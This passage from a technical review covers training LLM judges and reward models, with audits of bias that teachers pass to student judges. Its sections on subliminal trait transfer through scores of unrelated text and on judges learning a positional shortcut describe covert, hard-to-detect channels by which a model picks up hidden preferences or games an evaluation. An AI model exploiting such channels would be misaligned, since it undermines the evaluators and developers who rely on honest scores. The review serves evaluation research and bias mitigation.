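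Hong and colleagues then asked whether all of this signal is worth learning from. They measured the entropy H of each next-token distribution, which is higher when the probability is more spread out, and defined the entropy shift at token t as

ΔH = H(student) − H(self-teacher)

If the student splits its probability evenly over four words, its entropy is 1.39. If the self-teacher puts 0.97 on one of them and 0.01 on each of the others, its entropy is 0.17 and the shift is +1.22. This happened in a judgment about an explanation of some TypeScript code. The annotator had written "correctly includes", and the self-teacher put 0.97 on "Correctness" where the student was undecided. The shift is negative when the annotator's explanation makes the self-teacher less certain than the student. In a judgment about a story, the student put 0.83 on "Originality", but the annotator had stressed "factually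 verifiable" details, and the self-teacher spread its probability over alternatives such as "Correctness" and "Fidelity".

The researchers suspected that large positive shifts teach the student to memorise one word for a criterion, while negative shifts teach it to consider several suitable ones. They therefore masked the 70% of tokens in each judgment with the highest shifts, and trained on the other 30%. These are the accuracies for Qwen3-30B-A3B, in percent:

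| Training | RM-Bench | RewardBench 2 | Chat | Factuality | Focus | Mathematics | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on verdicts | 85.8 | 74.8 | 74.1 | 71.8 | 80.0 | 87.4 | 92.4 |
| Self-teacher, all tokens | 85.5 | 74.8 | 76.7 | 78.5 | 86.3 | 81.4 | 87.3 |
| Self-teacher, masked | 87.8 | 77.2 | 80.5 | 79.2 | 85.7 | 84.2 | 88.4 |

Chat is a category of RM-Bench, and the last four columns are categories of RewardBench 2. Without the mask, the self-teacher was no better overall than reinforcement learning. It scored higher on categories where the choice of criterion matters and lower on mathematics and safety. With the mask, it scored about two points higher than reinforcement learning on both benchmarks. With a 4-billion-parameter model, the average over the two benchmarks was 76.1 for reinforcement learning, 77.7 for the self-teacher without the mask and 79.0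 with it.

The self-teacher differs from reinforcement learning in two ways, since it gives feedback on every token and also sees the annotators' explanations. Comparing the two methods therefore doesn't show how much each difference matters. Testing a self-teacher that sees only the correct verdict would separate their effects.

The evidence that the mask helps is fairly good, since it did so at both model sizes. The memorisation explanation is less certain, because only the larger model's results fit it. With the 30-billion-parameter model, keeping only the tokens with the highest shifts gave an average of 79.2, compared with 82.5 for the lowest and 80.2 for all tokens. With the smaller model, keeping the highest shifts gave 78.4, which also beat training on all tokens. Each setting appears to have had one training run, so differences of less than a point mean little.

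Longer feedback was not better. Hong and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 write a detailed rubric for every pair, nearly eight times as long as the human explanation. With the mask, the 4-billion-parameter model averaged 77.7 with rubrics and 79.0 with human explanations. The extra criteria may have distracted from the one that decided the annotator's preference.

Work on mathematics problems also suggests that feedback should be specific. In *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, Kara and Ersoy (2026) gave a self-teacher either a full reference solution or a critique that copied the student's correct steps and rewrote the wrong ones. The student solved 35.8% of problems when the self-teacher saw critiques and 30.6% when it saw reference solutions. The reference solutions were worded differently from the student's, so they pushed the student to change even its correct steps.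 The test had only 30 problems, and the researchers picked the best checkpoint on those same problems, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

### Learning to predict another judge's scores

*Self-Evaluation Is Already There* (Zhang, Shan and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to predict how an external judge, GPT-5.4, would score the model's own answers. The method, Self-Evaluation Elicitation, therefore has no self-teacher in the strict sense, but it belongs here because the researchers argue that training mostly brings out an ability the model already has.

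The model, Qwen3-4B-Base, answers a prompt and then writes five scores from 0 to 9, for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. GPT-5.4 scores the same answer. Training alternates between two phases:

1. Reinforcement learning rewards good answers and accurate predictions. The reward is 0.7 times the answer's quality (the mean of GPT-5.4's first three scores, divided by 9) plus 0.3 times the calibration, (1 − e/9)², where e is the average error of the five predictions.
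2. The researchers replace the predicted scores with GPT-5.4's and fine-tune the model on the result, with the loss covering only the five score tokens.

The loss leaves out the answer because many of the answers are bad. The researchers deliberately include low-scoring ones so that the model learns the whole scale, and a loss over every token would teach it to write those answers again. It would also bury five score tokens among hundreds of others. The table shows both effects on HelpSteer2's validation prompts:

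| Training | Answer quality | Calibration |
|---|---|---|
| None, with a few examples in the prompt | 0.644 | 0.632 |
| Reinforcement learning only, about 5,000 prompts | 0.662 | 0.675 |
| Fine-tuning on score tokens only | 0.642 | 0.696 |
| Both phases, loss over all tokens | 0.652 | 0.674 |
| Both phases, loss over score tokens | 0.704 | 0.731 |

A calibration of 0.632 corresponds to an average error of about 1.8 points, and 0.731 to about 1.3. The trained model's predictions also moved closer to the scores of two judges not used in training, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. All the evaluators were language models, so it is unknown whether the predictions match human scores any better.

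The method reduces the number of prompts needed much more than the amount of judging. It needed only 160 different prompts, but the model wrote eight answers to each one in each of 15 rounds, so GPT-5.4 had 19,200 answers to score.

It is hard to tell from the starting calibration of 0.632 how much of the ability the model had before training. Zhang and colleagues compare that figure with random guessing, but a model that wrote the same five plausible scores every time could do much better than random. In the two examples they print, the untrained model gave the same scores, 8, 8, 8, 2 and 2, to a factually wrong answer about the AK-47 and to poor advice on fixing a program. GPT-5.4 gave the answer about the rifle 2 for helpfulness and 1 for correctness. A correlation between predicted and actual scores would have shown whether the untrained model could tell its good answers from its bad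 ones.

The results after training are better evidence. The trained model stayed well calibrated on answers with very low and very high scores, which it couldn't have done by always guessing the same score. It learned this from answers to just 160 prompts, so it had probably gained most of the knowledge it needed in pretraining.

### When the extra information is wrong

The methods differ in what they need from outside the model and in how errors in that information reach the student:

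| Method | Outside information | Source in the experiments | Likely effect of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-J | Reference answers | GPT-4 | Good answers that differ from the reference get low scores |
| Position-selective self-distillation | A short explanation for each pair | Human annotators | The student learns to apply the wrong criterion |
| Self-Evaluation Elicitation | Scores for the model's own answers | GPT-5.4 | The model predicts the external judge's mistakes |
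| Grading one criterion at a time | None | The model itself | Mistakes in the separate verdicts remain |

In mathematics, errors in the solutions a self-teacher sees can do little harm. In *On-Policy Self-Distillation Does Not Require Verified Privileged Information*, Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2026) gave a self-teacher a larger model's solutions, which ended in either a right or a wrong answer. On problems with images, the student's accuracy rose by 3.7 points with correct solutions and 3.0 with incorrect ones. On text problems, it rose by 1.95 points with either. Most of a wrong solution was still useful, and the tokens that state the final answer made up at most 2.3% of the student's text.

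This tolerance probably doesn't extend to a judge like Self-J, which outputs only a score. The whole loss is computed on the score token, so a wrong reference corrupts the only thing the student learns from. The solutions in the experiment were also probably nearly correct, since the larger model had solved every problem at least once. If a judge writes a long analysis, a wrong reference may do less harm to its reasoning, but it can still corrupt the verdict.

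A self-teacher may also resist a wrong reference. *On-Policy Self-Training* (2026) argues that faulty information changes the self-teacher's predictions only to the extent that the model finds it plausible. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) provides some support. When researchers replaced correct references with wrong ones, judges often ignored the reference and relied on their prior beliefs. The same tendency could make a self-teacher ignore a correct reference that contradicts a false belief, which is where the student most needs help.

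Using the judge's own answer as the reference doesn't solve this. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) found that this approach made judging more accurate when the judge's answer was right but less accurate when it was wrong.

References can also be correct but incomplete. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) checked a reference-based judge on 624 answers and found 5 cases where it was too lenient and 66 where it was too strict, mostly because the references left out other correct answers. If a reference lists only one of several correct answers, the self-teacher marks down the others, and a student trained on thousands of such cases will learn to do the same. A filter removes some bad labels from the constructed pairs in the previous section, but none of the methods in the table checks whether a reference or an explanation is right.

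*Rethinking Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) cites evidence that training reasoning models towards a better-informed copy of themselves can make them check and correct themselves less, even when the extra information is accurate. A plausible cause is that a self-teacher that already has the answer doesn't need to check it, so the student learns to sound equally sure without having the answer. Hong and colleagues avoided models that reason at length, partly for speed, so their results don't show whether judges that do so would have this problem.

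## Biases that pass from the teacher to the student judge

If GPT-4 overrates answers that read like its own, a student trained on its verdicts can learn the same bias. Good overall accuracy can hide this bias, so researchers need a test designed to detect it.

### How an audit finds a bias

An audit changes something that should not affect the score and checks whether the score changes. The cleanest version changes only the stated author, so any difference in score is bias. *BiasScope* (2026) describes a known bias of this kind, in which a judge rates the same text differently when the prompt mentions a well-known model such as GPT-4 instead of an anonymous label.

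Style and wording are harder to change without also changing quality. In *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) took pairs of responses that human annotators had compared and had Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrite both. Gemini gave the worse response a misleading feature, such as extra length, citations or a confident tone, and removed or weakened that feature in the better one. Gemini 2.5 Pro then judged the rewritten pairs, and the researchers kept those where it still agreed with the human choice. Other tests kept the responses unchanged but swapped their order or added a claim that most people prefer the worse one.

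To keep ignorance from counting as bias, the main measure covers only pairs that the judge got right before the change:

bias sensitivity = right verdicts that became wrong / all originally right verdicts

The last column below also uses the flips in the other direction, and gives the net loss of accuracy in percentage points:

| Judge | Judge training | Accuracy before the change | Bias sensitivity | Net loss |
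|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | None | 83.9% | 10.2% | 2.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | None | 71.8% | 26.9% | 10.4 |
| JudgeLM-7B | GPT-4's judgments | 53.4% | 31.6% | 10.7 |
| Auto-J-13B | GPT-4's judgments | 65.6% | 38.5% | 21.0 |
| Prometheus 2 7B | GPT-4's judgments | 66.1% | 42.4% | 20.0 |

Bias sensitivity still includes some noise, because a judge that is unsure about a pair may change its verdict after any edit. Claude, for example, changed 384 right verdicts to wrong ones, but also 291 wrong ones to right ones. Measured by net loss, JudgeLM is about as biased as Qwen2.5-7B with no judge training, while Auto-J and Prometheus 2 are twice as biased. GPT-4's labels may not be the cause, because these judges have older base models than Qwen2.5, and GPT-3.5-Turbo lost 21.5 points without any judge training.

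When researchers can't hold quality fixed, they can use a second judge as a control. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), which evaluates judges for an AI dental hygiene coach, does this to check whether a judge favours the model from its own family. The control judge is from a different family than either of the two models being compared, so it should also prefer that model if the model really is better. The paper flags a bias only if the two judges differ in the predicted direction and the 95% interval excludes zero.

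### Student judges favour their teacher's answers

An audit of a finished judge doesn't show where its bias came from. In *Assistant-Guided Mitigation of Teacher Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (May 2025), Liu, Li and colleagues traced one bias to its source by fine-tuning the same student, Mistral-7B-Instruct, on written feedback and verdicts from either GPT-4 or GPT-3.5-Turbo. Both teachers judged the same response pairs, which came from two datasets that include GPT-4's own answers.

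To test for bias, the researchers used pairs from a dataset called OffsetBias in which GPT-4 had written the worse response on purpose. Its instructions had asked for factual errors or an incomplete answer, for example, or had led it off topic. Other models had written the better responses, so a judge that falls for GPT-4's style gets a low score. The table gives accuracy in percent:

| Training pairs | Teacher | Human votes on MT-Bench | OffsetBias | OffsetBias, trained only where the teachers agree |
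|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 57.1 | 32.2 | – |
| AutoJ-pairwise | GPT-3.5 | 69.5 | 26.9 | 23.0 |
| AutoJ-pairwise | GPT-4 | 70.0 | 18.2 | 18.0 |
| Preference Collection | GPT-3.5 | 68.1 | 31.4 | 32.0 |
| Preference Collection | GPT-4 | 73.4 | 25.3 | 24.7 |

GPT-4 was a better teacher than GPT-3.5 on ordinary pairs but a worse one on OffsetBias. Mistral already picked GPT-4's flawed response in 68% of the pairs before any training. On AutoJ-pairwise, training on GPT-3.5's judgments raised that rate to 73% and training on GPT-4's raised it to 82%, so about 9 of the 14 added points are specific to GPT-4.

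The last column separates the effect of the labels from that of the feedback. Liu and colleagues kept only the pairs on which both teachers agreed, so the two students learned from identical labels but different feedback. The gap between the students shrank from 8.7 to 5.0 points on AutoJ-pairwise but grew from 6.1 to 7.3 on Preference Collection. The researchers conclude that labels and feedback both contribute. The gap that remained in both datasets is good evidence for feedback, but the evidence for labels is weak because the gap shrank in only one dataset, where GPT-3.5's student got worse. Matching labels can also be biased if both teachers overrate GPT-4's answers.

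The written feedback shows the bias. In one example, GPT-4's feedback stressed informativeness, citations and depth, all typical of its own answers. In another, a student judge praised a response for its vividness and depth of knowledge but overlooked that it was off topic.

### Adding an assistant from another family

The same paper proposes a remedy, AGDe-Judge, which adds a cheaper assistant model without the teacher's bias:

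1. The assistant judges the same pairs as the teacher. The pairs on which they agree train a small model with DPO, and that model measures how clearly each labelled winner beats the loser. The researchers drop pairs with a small margin.
2. The assistant lists severe flaws in both responses, then rewrites the teacher's feedback to take them into account.
3. The student trains on the remaining labels and the rewritten feedback.

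If M is the probability that the DPO model gives a response and M₀ the probability before its training, the margin in the first step is

log [M(winner) / M₀(winner)] − log [M(loser) / M₀(loser)]

The table compares this with simpler uses of the assistant. "Standard" is the average accuracy over six ordinary benchmarks, in percent:

| What the student learns from | OffsetBias, GPT-3.5 assisting | Standard | OffsetBias, Qwen2.5-7B assisting | Standard |
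|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's judgments | 18.2 | 74.4 | 18.2 | 74.4 |
| The assistant's judgments | 26.9 | 74.7 | 36.0 | 75.0 |
| Both, mixed together | 19.4 | 73.7 | 33.5 | 74.7 |
| Each separately, then averaging the two students' weights | 29.3 | 76.1 | 34.0 | 76.8 |
| AGDe-Judge | 39.1 | 77.1 | 37.3 | 77.1 |

AGDe-Judge doubled the score on OffsetBias, although the student still picked GPT-4's flawed response in about 61% of pairs. When Qwen was the assistant, a student trained only on Qwen's judgments scored 36.0, so not copying GPT-4 was enough to get most of the improvement. AGDe-Judge's main advantage over that student was two points of ordinary accuracy.

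The size of the improvement is also uncertain. With GPT-3.5 assisting, a margin cut-off of 5 gave 39.1, while 0 gave 27.7 and 10 gave 23.9. The researchers compared the cut-offs on the same benchmarks they report. Filtering the labels without rewriting the feedback gave 27.4, and rewriting without filtering gave 33.5, which again suggests that the bias passes mainly through the feedback.

### Favouring a model's relatives

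A judge can also favour text that it didn't write. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama-3.3-70B each answer 30,000 prompts. They trained copies of two smaller models on each set of answers, then used the three large models to judge the smaller models' answers.

Suppose GPT-4o's student beats Gemini's student in 60% of comparisons when GPT-4o is the judge, but in only 40% when Gemini is. The average is 50%, and GPT-4o's figure is 20% above it. The leakage score is the mean of this excess for the two judges. For Mistral-7B students of GPT-4o and Gemini, the score depended on how closely the judge was related to the model that wrote the training answers:

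| Relation of the judge to the writer of the training answers | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The writer had itself trained on the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Another model in the same series | 8.9% |
| An older series from the same company | 2.8% |

The effect did not appear in every pair of models. With GPT-4o and Llama, the score was −0.1% for one kind of student and 1.7% for the other, while every pair that included Gemini scored between 16% and 28%. The score compares two judges, so it can't detect a preference they share. GPT-4o and Llama may share one, in which case neither would be a good check on the other.

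The three judges did no better than guessing when asked whether they recognised their student's writing. A small classifier, however, identified which of three students had written an answer 82% of the time, so the students' writing does differ. When another model rewrote the answers to remove their style, the leakage score fell from 17.5% to 9.0% for GPT-4o and Gemini, but only from 18.8% to 14.6% for Llama and Gemini.

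The students in these experiments write answers instead of judging them. If GPT-4's labels favour models trained on GPT-4's answers, a student judge could learn to favour those models too, but Li and colleagues did not test this. They found much less leakage in students trained on a model's preferences between responses (5.2%) than in students trained on its answers (23.6%). This agrees with the evidence that a teacher's text transmits more bias than its verdicts do.

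### How much self-preference is real

Explanations of teacher bias usually start with self-preference, a model's tendency to overrate its own answers. *UDA* (2025) compared several models' ratings of their own answers with other judges' ratings and found differences from −38% to +90% on one dataset, so some models underrate their own answers.

A judge may prefer its own answer because that answer is better, so studies such as *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compare its verdict with an outside standard. However, a judge that wrongly prefers its own answer may simply be unable to tell which answer is right. If it couldn't solve a problem, it may be just as likely to accept a wrong solution from another source.

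Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, published in January 2026, tested this by removing the judge's own answer. They took questions on which the judge had given the worse of two answers, and replaced its answer with another model's answer that had also lost to the same opponent. If s is the probability that the judge gives to the inferior answer, then

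self-preference = s(own inferior answer) − s(another model's inferior answer)

If a judge gives its own wrong answer a probability of 0.38 and another model's wrong answer 0.33, only the 0.05 difference counts as self-preference. The other 0.33 reflects difficulty with the question.

With this baseline applied to four earlier experimental designs (37,448 comparisons in all), only 51% of the earlier examples of self-preference stayed statistically significant. On average, the baseline accounted for 89.6% of the measured effect. Asking judges to reason first did not reliably reduce the remainder, and increased it for some Qwen models.

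The baseline also changes which models look most biased. These are the results for Qwen2.5 chat models on AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended requests:

| Size of judge | Probability given to its own inferior answer | Self-preference after the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 49.8% | −0.2 points |
| 1.5B | 48.7% | −0.4 points |
| 3B | 41.4% | −2.3 points |
| 7B | 37.6% | 4.9 points |
| 14B | 24.9% | 9.2 points |
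| 32B | 22.3% | 11.9 points |

After the correction, the largest model looks worst instead of the smallest. The small models were close to guessing. The large ones made fewer mistakes, but a larger share of those mistakes favoured their own answers. The exact figures are uncertain because three language models decided which AlpacaEval answers were inferior, and two inferior answers may not be equally bad.

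For a judge trained on its own scores, the correction changes the explanation for the wrong labels but doesn't make the labels more accurate. If the judge can't tell a wrong answer from a right one, its label is wrong whoever wrote the answer. Hiding the author or using another model's responses won't fix this, though a reliable reference answer might.

Real self-preference does the most damage when the training data mixes the judge's own answers with other models' answers. In Yasunaga and colleagues' recipe, versions of one model wrote all the synthetic responses, so an equal bonus for each would not change their ranking. But suppose every pair contains one answer by the judge and one by another model, and the judge's answer is worse in 40% of pairs. If self-preference adds 12 percentage points to the error rate on that 40%, it makes about 5% of all labels wrong, always in the judge's favour.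 Larger models are usually more attractive as teachers, but they may also have a greater need to be checked for self-preference.

### Traits that travel through scores of unrelated text

All the biases so far involve something visible in the answers, such as length or style. Kim and Choi showed in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (October 2026) that a judge's preference can also pass to a student through scores on text unrelated to that preference.

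The students were Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and Qwen3-1.7B, and each wrote lists of numbers or invented words. The judge was the student's own base model, which the researchers had made to prefer one animal, either with a sentence in its prompt or by fine-tuning. It scored each list by the log-probability it gave the list, not with a rating out of 10. The student wrote eight lists per prompt, and training made the higher-scoring ones more likely. Lists that broke the format or contained an animal's name got the lowest score in their group of eight.

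For each run with a judge that preferred one animal, for example warblers, the researchers did a matching run with a judge that preferred another, such as slugs. They then measured how far the two students' preferences between the animals had moved apart. The experiment combined two student models, two ways of building the judge, two kinds of list and six pairs of animals, for a total of 48 conditions. The researchers excluded two conditions because too many of the starting model's lists broke the rules, leaving 46.

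The trait passed to the student in 18 of the 46 conditions, or 17 with a stricter 5% limit on false discoveries. The effects were small. In the 18 conditions, S, which is half the difference between the two students' changes in log-odds, ranged from 0.011 to 0.082. The two students' odds of naming one animal over the other therefore differed by 2% to 18%. The researchers sampled actual answers in twelve conditions, and no condition showed a reliable change in those answers after correction for multiple tests.

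Kim and Choi confirmed the cause in two conditions by removing the part of the score on which the two judges differed and keeping the part they shared. S fell from 0.073 to −0.034 in one condition and from 0.089 to 0.004 in the other, although the students changed about as much overall. The judges favoured invented words that shared letters with their animal's name, and each judge slightly preferred either larger or smaller numbers.

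A judge built from a different base model had no detectable effect. When the two students swapped judge models, none of the 46 conditions passed the test. Judges with 8 billion parameters, including those from the student's own family, also failed in all 16 trials. These judges showed the trait in their scores, but they favoured different lists from the ones that would have influenced the student. Averaged over the 46 conditions, S was 0.002 with a judge from the other family and 0.016 with one from the student's own family. The interval for the smaller figure is −0.001 to 0.005, so a weak effect remains possible.

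Kim and Choi also built judges that favoured rude, harsh or persuasive answers. At the end of training, six of twelve conditions showed a reliable effect, but in two of these the student moved away from the judge's preference. For rudeness and harshness, the Qwen student's implied choices of how to answer moved up to one percentage point towards the judge's.

These students generate text and learn from scores of their own writing. A student judge learns to reproduce scores of text that others wrote, so it is an inference that biases also pass to student judges. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (2026) is somewhat closer to the student judge's case, because its biased judges passed traits to students through labels that recorded only which of two outputs was better. But those students also generate text, and the paper leaves tests across model architectures to future work.

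If the inference holds, a judge is most at risk when it trains on scores from an identical copy of itself. A teacher with a different base model would partly protect against hidden traits, but not against ordinary biases, since a Mistral student did pick up GPT-4's preferences.

### Testing the remedies

Using several teachers helps only if their biases differ, because averaging leaves a shared bias in place. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that one of four judges lacked the length bias of the other three, a difference that can't be seen from accuracy alone. But Zhou and colleagues found some length bias in all 18 judges they tested, and even the best reversed 11% of its correct verdicts when the worse answer became longer. The choice of second teacher also matters. Mixing GPT-3.5's judgments with GPT-4's raised the student's OffsetBias score by only 1.2 points,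 while mixing in Qwen2.5-7B's raised it by 15.3.

An assistant from another model family is therefore the better-supported remedy, provided it is unrelated to the teacher. That can be hard to confirm, since most developers don't disclose their training data, and GPT-4o and Llama appeared to share preferences. Auditing a candidate assistant for the teacher's known biases is safer than relying on the company name. The evidence is also narrow, because Liu and colleagues studied bias towards only one teacher, GPT-4, and mainly with one student model.

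A few clean labels can reduce a bias that developers have already identified. Li and colleagues collected human-labelled pairs in which one response came from a model trained on GPT-4's outputs, then measured how much more often GPT-4 erred in favour of that model than against it. The difference was 17.8 points. Changing the prompt and paraphrasing the responses did not reduce it (18.3 and 18.7 points). Having GPT-4 reason before judging lowered it to 15.6, and adjusting the scores with a held-out set lowered it to 7.3. Such an adjustment works only if the developer can tell which responses need it, from their source or from a feature such as length.

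Clean labels also help measure a bias, and the number needed is manageable. Suppose a student judge errs on 60% of pairs where the teacher wrote the worse answer, and on 40% of comparable pairs where an unrelated model wrote it. With 100 pairs of each kind, this 20-point gap is nearly three standard errors. A 10-point gap would need about 400 pairs of each kind to stand out as clearly. For stylistic biases, developers can then add training pairs in which the worse answer has the misleading feature. Zhou and colleagues report that this reduced bias while largely preserving general accuracy.

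## Performance on new data and under optimisation

Developers usually test a student judge on data much like its training data. In use, the judge also scores responses from newer models and answers to questions it has never seen. If it supplies the reward in reinforcement learning, it scores outputs from a model trained to raise those scores. Good results on familiar data are weak evidence of how well it will perform in these conditions. In PAJAMA, for example, the students that matched GPT-4 best on familiar pairs did worse on RewardBench.

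### Newer responses and unseen questions

Singh and colleagues tested how judges' performance changes as newer models appear. They took Olympiad-style mathematics problems with known answers from the DeepScaleR dataset and had nine chat models attempt each problem 20 times. The weaker and mostly older models, such as Gemma 2 9B, solved 17 to 26% of the problems, while the stronger ones, such as Llama 3.3 70B, solved 42 to 50%. Judges compared pairs of solutions, one correct and one wrong, from the same model, so they couldn't succeed by recognising a model's style.

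GPT-4o wrote judgments of the pairs, and the researchers used the known answers to sort these into right and wrong. They fine-tuned three student judges in three ways: on the right judgments only (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT), with DPO on right judgments against wrong ones, and with both losses. Because the labels came from known answers, they were clean, and label noise can't explain the results that follow. The weak-response and strong-response sets also cover the same questions.

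The table shows changes in consistent accuracy, in percentage points. The first three numeric columns cover unseen questions, and the last compares unseen questions with new solutions to training questions.

| Judge | Training | Trained on weak responses: strong minus weak test | Strong test: gain from training on strong responses | Weak test: gain from training on strong responses | Trained on strong responses: unseen minus seen questions |
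|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | −3.0 | – | – | −0.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | SFT | −4.1 | 0.3 | −1.9 | −4.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | DPO | −5.5 | 7.0 | 0.2 | −2.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Both | −3.2 | 4.0 | −0.9 | −5.9 |
| Ministral-8B | None | −4.7 | – | – | 0.4 |
| Ministral-8B | SFT | −4.0 | 2.0 | −3.3 | 0.6 |
| Ministral-8B | DPO | −1.6 | 4.3 | 0.7 | −5.5 |
| Ministral-8B | Both | −3.5 | 7.6 | 2.1 | −6.4 |
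| Mistral-24B | None | −2.7 | – | – | 0.3 |
| Mistral-24B | SFT | −0.9 | 1.1 | −1.6 | −2.4 |
| Mistral-24B | DPO | −3.2 | 4.4 | −2.3 | −9.4 |
| Mistral-24B | Both | −6.2 | 5.9 | −2.9 | −10.2 |

Judges trained on weak responses lost 0.9 to 6.2 points when judging strong ones, but untrained judges also lost 2.7 to 4.7 points. The average loss was about 3.5 points with or without training. Most of the drop therefore seems to come from strong models' mistakes being harder to spot, whereas Singh and colleagues conclude that judges don't generalise to newer models.

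The next column is better evidence that training data becomes outdated, because the test stays the same and only the training responses change. Training on strong responses raised accuracy on the strong test in all nine cases, by 4.1 points on average, and lowered accuracy on the weak test by an average of only 1.1 points. A developer who can build only one training set should therefore use responses from the newest models. Each test has 2,500 pairs, so any single difference of about a point could be due to chance.

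Singh and colleagues write that larger judges benefit more from newer responses, and they attribute the 7.6-point gain to Mistral-24B trained with DPO. Their table of raw accuracies, however, shows that gain for Ministral-8B trained with both losses. With DPO alone, the two models gained almost the same amount.

Updating an old judge takes less compute than training a new one, so the paper also tests a further round of training on strong responses for the DPO judges trained on weak ones. It reports that the advantage of training from scratch then largely disappeared for two of the three models, but the raw accuracies don't support this. On strong responses, the extra round improved the old judges by 3.3 points (Llama), 0.0 (Ministral) and 0.7 (Mistral), while judges trained from scratch beat the old ones by 7.0, 4.3 and 4.4 points. The published figure appears to compare the updated judge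 with the old one instead of the retrained one. The extra round was only about 1,000 steps, against 2,800 for a full run, so a longer update might do better.

Unseen questions caused the largest losses. Untrained judges scored about the same on both sets of questions, so the unseen ones were not much harder. A likely cause is that the trained judges memorised the answers to their training questions during three passes over 70,000 pairs. A judge that has memorised an answer only has to check which solution reaches it. Memorisation would also fit the finding that Mistral-24B, the largest model, lost the most with DPO. It is an advantage if the judge will only grade a fixed exam, but otherwise a test that reuses training questions overstates the judge's skill.

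The same effects were smaller on MMLU-Pro, whose multiple-choice questions cover 14 subjects and depend more on knowledge. Training on strong responses improved performance by 1.3 to 4.4 points, and performance was 1.1 to 4.5 points lower on unseen questions.

### A judge trained on expert ratings

*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* uses experts' ratings of critiques in a subject without checkable answers. These ratings should contain fewer systematic errors than a model's scores, so the paper is a useful comparison for judges trained on such scores.

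The researchers fine-tuned Qwen 3.6-27B to print a single digit without reasoning first, and took the expected score as its rating. They trained a small set of added weights and left the original ones unchanged. For an expert rating y, the target was the bell curve from Section 1:

q(k) ∝ exp(−(k − y)² / 2σ²), for k = 0, 1, …, 9

The researchers then measured how often the judge puts two critiques in the wrong order, giving some pairs more weight than others. Training for three passes over the data reduced this error on all five train-test splits. The judge closed about half the gap to Claude Opus 4.8, which rated each critique three times with full reasoning. It also often matched Claude Sonnet 4.5.

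Most of the improvement was on bad critiques. One test split contained 100 critiques that the expert had rated at 0.1 or less on a scale from 0 to 1. The untrained model gave scores of at least 0.9 to 29% of the model-written ones and 10% of the human-written ones. After training, it scored none of them that high. The model-written critiques had passed a filter that used judge models, so this dataset may contain unusually many bad critiques that judge models score highly.

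A judge could achieve this gain by learning to distrust the style of model-written text. To check, the researchers had the critiques rewritten and translated into Mandarin. The gain persisted after rewriting, which rules out memorised wording but not superficial cues that survive a paraphrase. In Mandarin, the trained judge did worse than the untrained model on two of the five splits.

Longer training fixed much of this on the one split where the researchers tried it:

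| Test language | Error before training | After 3 passes | After 12 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.1106 | 0.0758 | 0.0532 |
| Mandarin | 0.0980 | 0.0835 | 0.0547 |

The longer run did better even though it had less training data. It used 262 critiques instead of 343 because the researchers had set aside a quarter of the training arguments for validation.

Long training is risky when labels contain errors. Zhao's student fitted the good labels first and the bad ones later, and EleutherAI stopped training early to limit how many mistakes the model copied. The conceptual judge trained long enough that it could have memorised its labels. A measure of how well its scores fit the training ratings rose from 0.20 after three passes to 0.98 after twelve. But the ratings came from an expert, so the judge was probably still learning mostly real information about quality late in training. The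 bell curve also reduces the effect of small errors in the ratings, because it leaves some probability on the neighbouring digits.

The shorter run, three passes over 343 critiques, also used only about 1,000 training examples. The longer run, twelve passes over 262 critiques, used about 3,100. Most student judges in earlier sections were trained on at least 10,000, so "longer" here means long enough to learn the task at all.

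If the ratings had come from a biased teacher model, the same twelve passes would have trained the judge to reproduce the bias more closely. Choosing when to stop therefore requires clean validation labels, even if the training set has none. The result comes from a single split, and the test ratings share any quirks of the experts who rated the training data, so it is uncertain how far the result generalises.

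### Correct labels and the wrong lesson

A judge can learn the wrong task even when every label is correct. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) studies judges that read the log of an AI agent's run and name the step where it went wrong. One benchmark for this task, Who&When Pro, creates its test cases by inserting an error at a known step. In runs by ALFAgent, a text-game agent, this also makes the agent's written reasoning stop after the faulty step. In 310 of 311 runs, a judge can therefore find the error by picking the last step that contains reasoning, without reading what the reasoning says.

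Xu and Gao fine-tuned two Qwen models on the correct steps, twice each with different random seeds, and tested them on tasks that were not in their training data. Each judge found the error in 310 or 311 of the 311 runs. DeepSeek V4 Pro then wrote a sentence of plausible reasoning for every later step that had none. The inserted error stayed exactly where it was. These are the accuracies, in percent:

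| Judge | Original runs | Generic sentence added after the error | Task-related reasoning added after the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, prompted | 58.8 | 61.1 | 54.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, prompted | 57.2 | 54.7 | 48.2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, prompted | 5.5 | 5.1 | 6.1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, fine-tuned, first seed | 100.0 | 70.4 | 2.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, fine-tuned, second seed | 99.7 | 40.5 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, prompted | 51.4 | 50.5 | 46.9 |
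| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned, first seed | 99.7 | 86.5 | 64.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned, second seed | 99.7 | 98.4 | 68.8 |

The fine-tuned judges lost 31 to 99 points, while the prompted ones lost at most 9. Extra text alone did not cause the drop, since the second-seed judges' accuracy did not fall when the researchers also put the generic sentence in the steps before the error. Rewording the faulty step made no difference either. Whenever a judge's answer changed from right to wrong, the judge had picked a later step, so the judges had come to depend on where the reasoning stopped.

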